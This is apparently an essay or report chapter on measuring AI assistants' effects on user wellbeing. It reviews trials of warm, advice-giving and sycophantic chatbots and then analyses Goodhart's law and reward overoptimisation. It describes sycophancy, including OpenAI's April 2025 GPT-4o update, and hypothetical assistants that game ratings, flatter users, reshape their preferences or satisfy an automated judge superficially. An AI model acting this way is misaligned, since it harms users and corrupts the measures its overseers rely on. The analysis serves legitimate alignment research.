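The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations, and someone can be sad to lose something without being hooked on it. The changes were also only a few points on a 100-point scale, and Kirk and colleagues describe them as early signals.

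The choice of topic made a larger difference. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the AI more than people who discussed policy, by 8.6 points, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Part of this is unsurprising, because the questions about reliance covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, and few people need personal advice about government policy. Still, the result is a reason for caution in reading Ruth's logs, because her coming back with the same problem doesn't show that the last conversation helped with it.

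People liked the moderately warm versions most and were also most attached to them. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on a scale from −1 (the coldest version) to 1 (the warmest), so ordinary assistants are already on the warm side.

### Taking advice

Ratings and measures of attachment don't show what people do after they close the app. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people from a representative British sample to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers used eight versions of the advice conversation, varying how cautious, practical and personalised they instructed the chatbot to be. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants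 returned to say how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem with the AI, 75.6% said they had done what it suggested. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said so.

The control group's results weaken this evidence that people found the advice worth having. People who had only talked about their hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice in 59.5% of cases, so discussing a problem added 16 percentage points. All of these figures are self-reported.

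People who got advice from the chatbot ended up no better off than the control group, who chatted with it about hobbies. Their wellbeing was lower than the control group's for a while, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. It may have had little to do with the quality of the advice. The advice group had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem, while the control group had been thinking about something they enjoyed, so their answers might have differed even if the chatbot had said nothing useful to either.

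The lack of a lasting difference is also less informative than it seems. Suppose that following the advice really did raise someone's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a good result for 20 minutes' conversation. The share of people who followed advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the advice groups, so the average difference would be

0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations.

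If the nine groups were about the same size, the control group had around 256 people, and the random error in the comparison was about 0.07 standard deviations before adjusting for how people felt at the start. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size. It also compared one conversation with another, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation.

Within the advice groups, behaviour and self-reports agreed. People whose chatbot had access to their personal information were more likely to follow its advice (77.7% versus 73.6%) and reported higher wellbeing than people who got impersonal advice. The personal information may have led to better advice, or users may just have felt better for being known.

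### Approving of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied conversations in which people ask an AI about their own behavior, such as whether they were right to shout at a sister. A sycophantic AI flatters people or agrees with them too readily. The researchers found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone.

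They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response to it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. After hearing from a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

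Ratings, trust and the intention to return were all higher for the AI that made people less willing to reconcile. The pleasure of being told they were right could have raised all three.

The experiments didn't measure wellbeing, though. Ruth's unwillingness to apologise is bad for the other person, but it may or may not be bad for her. An objective list theorist who counts close relationships as a good would expect her to be worse off, while a hedonist would want to know how she felt a month later. The experiments also recorded what people intended to do, and some of them may have acted differently.

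### Taking the product away

Researchers can also learn how a product affects people by paying them to stop using it. Before the American election in 2020, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues did this with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. Some people deactivated their accounts for six weeks and others for the first week. *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state* compares the two groups on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better, and those who left Instagram for six weeks scored 0.041 better.

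An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Few people would notice a change that small, and detecting it took a very large experiment. Still, the direction of the effect conflicts with the usual reading of engagement data, because people were using these platforms freely and felt slightly better when they stopped. They weren't necessarily making a mistake by using them, since someone might accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with friends or the news.

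Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to go without AI for $40 a week. Half gave it up for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

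More than 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt they had more support (0.10), while spending no less time working.

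Some participants attributed the change to asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned this. More people described simply seeking out company or having more free time, and 42.3% of the answers reported little or no change in social life.

People reported less loneliness, more support and more meetings, so three kinds of evidence agree. But all three are self-reports by people who knew they had given up AI and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The researchers had the control group stop for a day to reduce this problem, but one result suggests that it remained. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group's self-reported time on AI was 0.43 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT logs, there was no significant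 difference in time, messages or sessions. People may really have cut down, since the logs were noisy and covered only one service, or they may have reported the change they thought they should have made.

People also dropped out unevenly. About 86% of the two-week group answered the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. If contented people were more likely to leave the control group, two weeks without AI would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but the adjustment could use only what they knew about the people who left.

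Neither emotional state nor broader psychological wellbeing changed significantly, but this doesn't show that the effect differed from that of leaving Facebook. The estimated difference in emotional state at follow-up was 0.076 standard deviations, which is larger than the Facebook effect. With a few hundred people, the margin of error was about 0.14 either way, so the study couldn't detect a difference of this size, though a study of thousands could have.

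When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had had an account for longer. The time they had spent using it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so stopping changes more of a long-time user's day. If so, Ruth's company would learn little from her minutes of use per day about what the assistant has displaced.

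### How much people use Claude, and how

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has combined surveys with its own logs. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) reports that people's wellbeing was generally more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. Participants answered questions about life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves, and their relationships. Anthropic matched their answers to records of their Claude use and interviewed some of them. Just under 70% said their lives were going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

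On Claude's main app, active minutes, active days and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four measures, even among the heaviest users. Heavier users of Claude Code, a tool for programmers, were slightly more satisfied and felt slightly more capable than lighter users.

Anthropic also asked whether people used AI deliberately or out of habit, and whether they felt in control of it. Deliberate use correlated with everything:

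| Measure of wellbeing | Correlation with deliberate use |
|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 |
| Relationships | 0.29 |
| Capability | 0.21 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 |

The study can't show that Ruth should use the assistant more deliberately or that she needn't worry about the hours, because nobody assigned people to use Claude deliberately. Deliberate use might improve people's lives, or people whose lives are going badly might drift into using AI out of habit. A general sense of being in charge of one's life might also lead to both deliberate use and a better life. Anthropic accepts that its data can't distinguish these explanations.

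The comparison between deliberate use and amount of use is also unequal. Deliberate use and wellbeing are both measured by survey, while amount of use comes from logs, so the shared-method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about raises only the correlation between deliberate use and wellbeing. The highest correlation is between two measures that are close in meaning, since a person who says she knows her own mind will probably also say that she uses AI on purpose. Deliberate use overlaps less with life satisfaction and accounts for only about 3% of its variation.

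The logs also leave out other companies' assistants, so someone who talks to ChatGPT all evening could look like a light user. And if some people use Claude heavily because it helps and others because they are miserable, the two groups could cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero between use and wellbeing.

Of the four measures, only capability changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Faisal reports that the drop was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds. In interviews about skills, however, 80% of people said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. These findings could both be true, because the summary also reports that 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. A person who can now build a website with Claude has gained an ability,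 but may feel less capable when she thinks about building one alone.

People whose use of Claude increased over the six months felt slightly more capable, if anything, but everyone in the study used Claude, so there was no group to show what would have happened without it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from this finding that AI isn't to blame for the decline. Anthropic notes that many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make anyone feel less competent.

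Anthropic was also studying its own product. A company that sells a chatbot benefits from a finding that hours of use are harmless, and Anthropic held the logs and used Claude to score the attitudes to AI that people expressed in interviews. It also wrote its own questions instead of using established ones. Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, as saying that validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. Anthropic did publish the fall in capability, which counts in its favour. Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. Outside researchers could settle some of these doubts if they had access to the same data.

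*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a larger survey of 20,847 people, about 10% of whom used AI at least daily, and links greater use to more symptoms of depression. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, although the two seem to conflict, because the survey compares frequent users with people who use AI little or not at all, whereas Anthropic compared active users with one another. The survey also has difficulty separating cause from effect, because people who are depressed may use AI more.

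### Where the measures disagreed

These are the main disagreements between different kinds of evidence about the same people:

| Study | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm AI more engaging, by 11 points at first and 4 later | No more helpful (0.2 points), and no discernible psychosocial benefit |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness when conversations ended rose 1.9 points a week | Feeling understood fell 1.7 points a week |
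| Luettgau and colleagues | 16 percentage points more people followed advice | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
| Cheng and colleagues | Higher ratings and more willingness to return | Less willingness to repair a relationship |
| Allcott and colleagues | People normally chose to use Facebook | They felt 0.060 standard deviations better without it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reported time on AI fell by 0.43 standard deviations | No significant change in logged time |
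| Anthropic | Deliberate use correlated 0.17 to 0.36 with wellbeing | Amount of use correlated at about zero |

The broad measures of wellbeing hardly moved in any of the experiments that included them. One explanation is that the scales are too noisy to register a real change. Noise does shrink an effect measured in standard deviations, because it increases the spread of the answers:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability.

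With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 0.10 would appear as 0.08, a difference too small to explain the results. For a true effect of 0.3 to appear as Facebook's 0.060, the reliability would have to be 0.04, and even a single question about life satisfaction is far more reliable than that.

Noise also makes effects harder to distinguish from chance, which is a more serious problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with a simple comparison, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. That is about 180 people per group for an effect of 0.3, but more than 4,000 for an effect of 0.060. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3. Measuring the same people repeatedly reduces the number needed, but a few hundred people are still too few to rule out small effects.

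A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Someone's answer to a question about life as a whole depends on their job, health and marriage, so a month of short conversations with a chatbot may barely affect it. Loneliness is closer to what changes when people stop asking a machine for help, and it did change. But life satisfaction scores do fall sharply when people lose their jobs. If a few weeks with or without an AI assistant had an average effect close to that size, these experiments would probably have found it.

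An average effect of 0.060 standard deviations, however, could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, that one person in ten improved by 0.6 standard deviations and the rest didn't change, or that many people benefited and nearly as many were harmed. The company couldn't tell from the average which kind of user Ruth is.

The trials may also have been too short. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had given up AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after it ended, but not when it ended. The effect on loneliness grew from 0.10 to 0.16, but the margins of error are wide enough that the increase could be chance. Six weeks without Facebook is short compared with the years most people have spent on it.

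The amount of contact was also small. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. Ruth, who talks to her assistant for about two hours a night, exceeds that in two evenings. Researchers can't easily assign people to her pattern of use. Partly for ethical reasons, Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to members of the general public having a single short conversation, so it provides little evidence about people who use AI intensively or in a crisis.

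## What changes when a learner acts to raise the measure

In these trials, researchers collected wellbeing scores but did not train an AI to raise them. If Ruth's company trained its assistant to raise her scores, the scores might track her wellbeing less well than before.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

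Donald Campbell, the psychologist who helped devise the multitrait-multimethod matrix, made a similar point about social statistics. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. His example was school tests, which can be good indicators of achievement under normal teaching. When teachers aim at the scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

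Neither law gives the size of the damage, which depends on how the learner raises the measure and what kinds of errors the measure contains.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies to Ruth and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. Suppose also that the ratings and the effects on her wellbeing both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest of 100 normally distributed scores is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The average gain in wellbeing is therefore

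0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations.

If the assistant could choose by wellbeing itself, it would gain the full 2.51. It loses half because the winning reply's score is high partly because the reply is good for Ruth and partly because of error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The players chosen are better than people picked at random, but less exceptional at basketball than in height.

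The ratings also become less useful for choosing among the best replies. In the top 1% by rating, the correlation with wellbeing is only about 0.18. But picking the top-rated reply from a larger set still raises expected wellbeing. The top-rated of ten billion replies would score about 6.4 standard deviations above average on the ratings and 3.2 on wellbeing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation among the top options disappears.

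A learner that knows the correlation can also correct for the error by expecting a gain of 1.25 instead of 2.51. If every proxy worked this way, Goodhart's law would be a reason to expect smaller gains, but not to be very alarmed.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, which can change the result completely.

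Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a glitch that greatly inflates its predicted rating, by an amount that varies from glitch to glitch and is unrelated to the reply's effect on Ruth. If any of the drafts has a glitch, the learner picks the one with the biggest glitch, which on average is no better for her than a reply picked at random.

| Replies to choose from | Chance of at least one glitch | Gain in wellbeing without glitches | Gain in wellbeing with glitches |
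|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.93 | 0.00 |

The ratings rise with each row of the table, but the benefit to Ruth rises at first and then disappears. A developer who tested the method on 100 replies would see little wrong with it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, selecting more and more strictly by the proxy eventually gives no gain in true value. If the errors are independent and have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the gain keeps growing.

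*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the tails of the errors get heavier. "Harmful" here can just mean worse than stopping earlier, as in the last two rows of the table. The result can be worse than a random choice only if the errors depend on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm can be unlimited if the largest errors belong to the worst options. This seems possible with flattery, since the most extravagant flattery might be both the most overrated reply and the worst for Ruth.

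El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% of options, as scored by the proxy, may be counterproductive. Selecting only the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. For comparison, people's ratings of their own wellbeing have a correlation of only about 0.42 with ratings by those who know them.

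Developers usually penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot guarantee a good outcome when errors in the score have heavy tails. A model could behave almost as before but occasionally write something with an extremely high score, which would raise its average score a lot without making it more useful.

Kwa and colleagues found some reassuring evidence in real systems. The scores that two open-source reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts had mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result. But they think the errors in such models are probably not independent of the true value, so the reassuring theorem may not apply.

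They also note that a limit on the score prevents this kind of failure. Ruth's star ratings have such a limit, but if fifty replies would all get five stars, the ratings can't show which is best. Minutes of use vary much more. A learner that maximises total minutes gains as much from one of Ruth's two-hour nights as from forty people who each get a recipe in three minutes.

### Raising the score without improving the life

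So far, the learner has only chosen among replies. It can also change the score without changing the wellbeing the score is supposed to track. Similarly, holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, even if the thermometer was accurate before.

The assistant could raise Ruth's ratings by asking for them just after it has made her laugh. It could change her preferences by persuading her to expect less from her friends, so that she is satisfied with a lonelier week. It could also act on what a sensor detects. If the company rewarded smiles, the assistant could tell more jokes, a mild version of Yudkowsky's example of a superintelligence that wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

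The calculation with 100 replies does not cover these cases because it assumes that the correlation of 0.5 still holds. The company would have estimated that correlation from conversations in which the assistant was not trying to influence the ratings, so the estimate may not apply once the assistant does try.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways Goodhart's law operates. First, choosing by an imperfect proxy introduces error. Second, the relationship between proxy and goal may differ at extremes. Third, the proxy may correlate with the goal without causing it. Fourth, someone may deliberately game the proxy.

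*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the third. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model could learn to favour length. A system trained on its scores would then write longer answers that are no better. The paper does not cover the fourth because its models were not capable enough to manipulate their reward, but it suggests that later models might be.

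A learner doesn't need to intend any of this, because training works the same way whether the assistant helped Ruth or caught her in a good mood.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

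OpenAI was already training its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

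The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Nobody outside the company has the data to separate their effects. Still, this is a rare case of a developer publicly linking a widely used assistant's behaviour to a particular kind of user feedback.

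Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. These tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so they shared many of the weaknesses of the new training signal. The model also did well on automated tests, but none of those used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

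OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help, since flattery may wear off. But Ruth could still be pleased in June that the assistant took her side against her sister in April, even if the sisters no longer speak.

### Preferences that the learner can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what a system should aim for when its actions can change what people want. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the idea at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each one after that at 100. If showing him nothing scores 0, three steps of conspiracy theories score

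−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would originally want the system never to show him such things, but once converted he would want to see nothing else.

Most people would favor the original Bob's preferences. But the same numbers could describe a man who hates running until he gets fit, and in his case the later preferences seem the better guide. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which preferences to follow. A developer also needs a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann found the same for people whose preferences don't change.

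Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it. A system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait but can use slower forms of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues found no planning length that reliably avoids both problems.

They then compared eight possible goals for such a system:

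| What the system tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ratings at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | The system may create preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Everything, rated by the person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Everything, rated by the person's initial preferences | The system may stop people changing their minds |
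| Everything, rated by the preferences they would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those preferences |
| Ratings at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | It may be able to do very little |
| Only the next rating | It may still choose clickbait |
| Everything, rated by one set of preferences judged to be correct | Someone has to choose the set |
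| Results that every possible set of the person's preferences rates at least as highly as having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

The third goal can still go badly, even though it gives the system no reason to win over a later version of the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

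Carroll and colleagues proposed the last goal themselves. It would let the assistant help Ruth sleep, as long as every version of her that the assistant could bring about would be glad of the help. It would not let the assistant encourage her to forgive her former partner if either the Ruth who forgives him or the Ruth who doesn't would object. This restriction protects her, but it also rules out encouragement that a good friend might sometimes risk giving.

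These simple examples assume that the system knows exactly what people want now and how its actions would change that. A real learner would know neither, but even if it knew both, the two Bobs would still disagree.

### Asking people later

If immediate ratings reward flattery, a developer could judge answers by later outcomes instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Its targets would include progress towards people's goals and less regret. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting answer may be fine, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

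They suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole series of conversations by their results and ranks the ones people regret less above the others.

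Only the last of the three uses real outcomes directly. The other two are proxies, and Anderson and colleagues say researchers would have to validate the cheapest against outcomes that matter. Their paper argues for this kind of training but does not test it.

One objection is that follow-up answers are too noisy and sparse to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and similar proxies, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good argument for collecting the answers but a weaker one for training on them, because training requires working out which behaviour made the difference.

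Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 16 / 0.05² = 6,400 people in each group. Testing fifty changes to the assistant, each against its own comparison group, would require 640,000 people to answer a survey months later. The largest companies have enough users, but few people answer surveys, and the model might be obsolete before the results arrived.

Another objection is that following people for months invades their privacy. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. That seems right, but it makes the noise worse. People who agree may differ from those who don't, and people who leave because the assistant made them miserable may never answer.

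The third objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would let people choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. The coach could challenge them, but it would have to explain why, and they could overrule it. They admit that labels and default settings would still steer people. Ruth might also choose the coach at breakfast and overrule it at eleven that night, so the developer would again have to decide which choice to trust.

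Carroll and colleagues' table shows another weakness of regret as a measure. A system that aims for low regret is judged by people's later preferences, which it can influence. The assistant could reduce Ruth's regret by helping her make better decisions, or by convincing her that her bad ones were unavoidable. Waiting six months to measure her regret lets the effect of a pleasant conversation fade, but it also gives the assistant more time to persuade her.

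Measuring later doesn't guarantee a better measure either. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" for the habit of training AI on immediate preferences and neglecting later consequences. They point to recommender systems as a precedent. Companies moved from clicks to "long-term value", but most measured it by whether people kept using the product.

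Denton and colleagues want developers to consider effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and people's sense of control over their lives. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A rating at the end of each task would have captured only the gains. They acknowledge that diary studies and long-running surveys are hard to scale up and usually produce findings too late to affect how developers build a model.

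### Limits on how far a learner may change someone

An alternative is to let the learner pursue its best estimate of wellbeing but restrict how it may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes five restrictions. The learner should not deepen conflicts between people's immediate wants and their longer-term values. When people look back on what happened, they should still endorse it. The learner should limit how much and how fast it changes their preferences. It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

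Kanwal and Tran think that following Carroll and colleagues' cautious criterion would often mean doing nothing. They argue that influence is unavoidable, and that a developer should control it instead of trying to eliminate it. A good tutor, for example, influences what pupils care about.

The limit on influence restricts how far the assistant can move people's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline, such as no assistant or a human tutor. Suppose Ruth's interest in seeing friends, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have fallen from 50 to 48 during a bad month without the assistant, but falls to 40 with it. The assistant has moved it by 8 points, so if the limit is 5, the company has to change the assistant.

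Nobody can observe the Ruth who never used the assistant. A company could estimate the 48 from similar people in a comparison group. But because the formula measures the distance between average preferences, the company would find no influence if the assistant made half its users 10 points more sociable and the other half 10 points less.

The requirement that people endorse the result afterwards has the same weakness as regret. The limits on influence and on false beliefs are meant to make that endorsement harder for a learner to manufacture, so the restrictions work better together than separately. But Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, what the baseline should be and how much influence to allow. A strict limit on influence would rule out good therapy, while a generous one would permit the manipulation the restrictions are meant to prevent.

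### Checks outside training, and several proxies at once

A company can also keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking. The GPT-4o update offers some support for this, because expert testers noticed something that the user tests did not show. This is only one case, and the testers' warning was vague. The warning also did not change OpenAI's decision, because the company gave more weight to the measures that looked good.

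A measure can lose its independence even if the company never trains on it. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of the assistant, surveys the users of each, and releases the version with the best results. If the versions' survey scores and true benefits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the released version will score about 1.87 standard deviations above average on the survey but only 0.93 on benefit. The company would need a new survey, or a different measure, to find out how much that version benefits users.

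What an assistant learns in training can also change a separate measure. If it learns to win high ratings by telling Ruth that everything is fine, it may raise her survey answers too. This would have less effect on her prescriptions or her sister's opinion.

Using several proxies at once reduces the loss from selection, provided that they go wrong in different ways. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a topic for future research, and the case with 100 replies shows how much it could help. The table gives the average gain in wellbeing, in standard deviations, when the assistant chooses by the average of several proxies that each correlate 0.5 with wellbeing:

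| Number of proxies | Errors independent | Half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.54 |

Two proxies with independent errors measure wellbeing better than ten that share half their error. Adding a second kind of evidence, such as sleep records, may therefore improve the measure more than adding nine more questions about how much Ruth liked the conversation.

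A learner can still raise an average by finding one proxy that is easy to raise. If the assistant raises one of ten proxies by 30 points and the rest don't change, the average goes up by 3. The company could use the median instead, which a single score can barely move. But the median would also miss a large benefit that showed up in only one proxy, such as better sleep. It also wouldn't help if the assistant persuaded Ruth that her life was going well, because that could raise every measure based on her own answers.

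### Scoring the assistant's behaviour instead

Real outcomes take a long time to appear, so some researchers test how models behave in conversations with simulated users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues turned research findings and existing tests into 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour expected to be good or bad for people. For example, a model gets credit for guiding a student towards working out an answer. Another language model reads each conversation and judges whether the behaviour occurred.

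The researchers ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six per model for each metric. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for that. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The gap between the best and worst models was much larger for avoiding undesirable behaviour (38.6 percentage points) than for showing desirable behaviour (15.9 points).

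When experts reviewed some of the conversations, the majority view matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. Two judges who guessed would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so a fairer measure is how much of the remaining gap they close:

(83.3 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 0.67.

This is reasonable agreement about what the models did, but it isn't evidence of how their behaviour affects people, because the users were simulated. A simulated Ruth can say that she feels lonely, but she has no life that could get better or worse. The benchmark relies on earlier research for the link between each behaviour and wellbeing, and that link may not hold for a different person or over months of use. Luettgau and colleagues' trial suggests that even advice people follow may not leave them better off.

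ImpactBench could still be useful as a check before release. It is much faster than a survey six months later, it exposes no real person to a bad model, and developers can repeat it after every update. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release the GPT-4o update, and a benchmark of this kind could include such a test.

Training on the scores would be riskier, since the assistant would learn to satisfy the automated judge. If the judge gave credit for questioning a user's version of events, the assistant could learn to ask Ruth one polite question about her sister's side of the argument and then agree with her as before.
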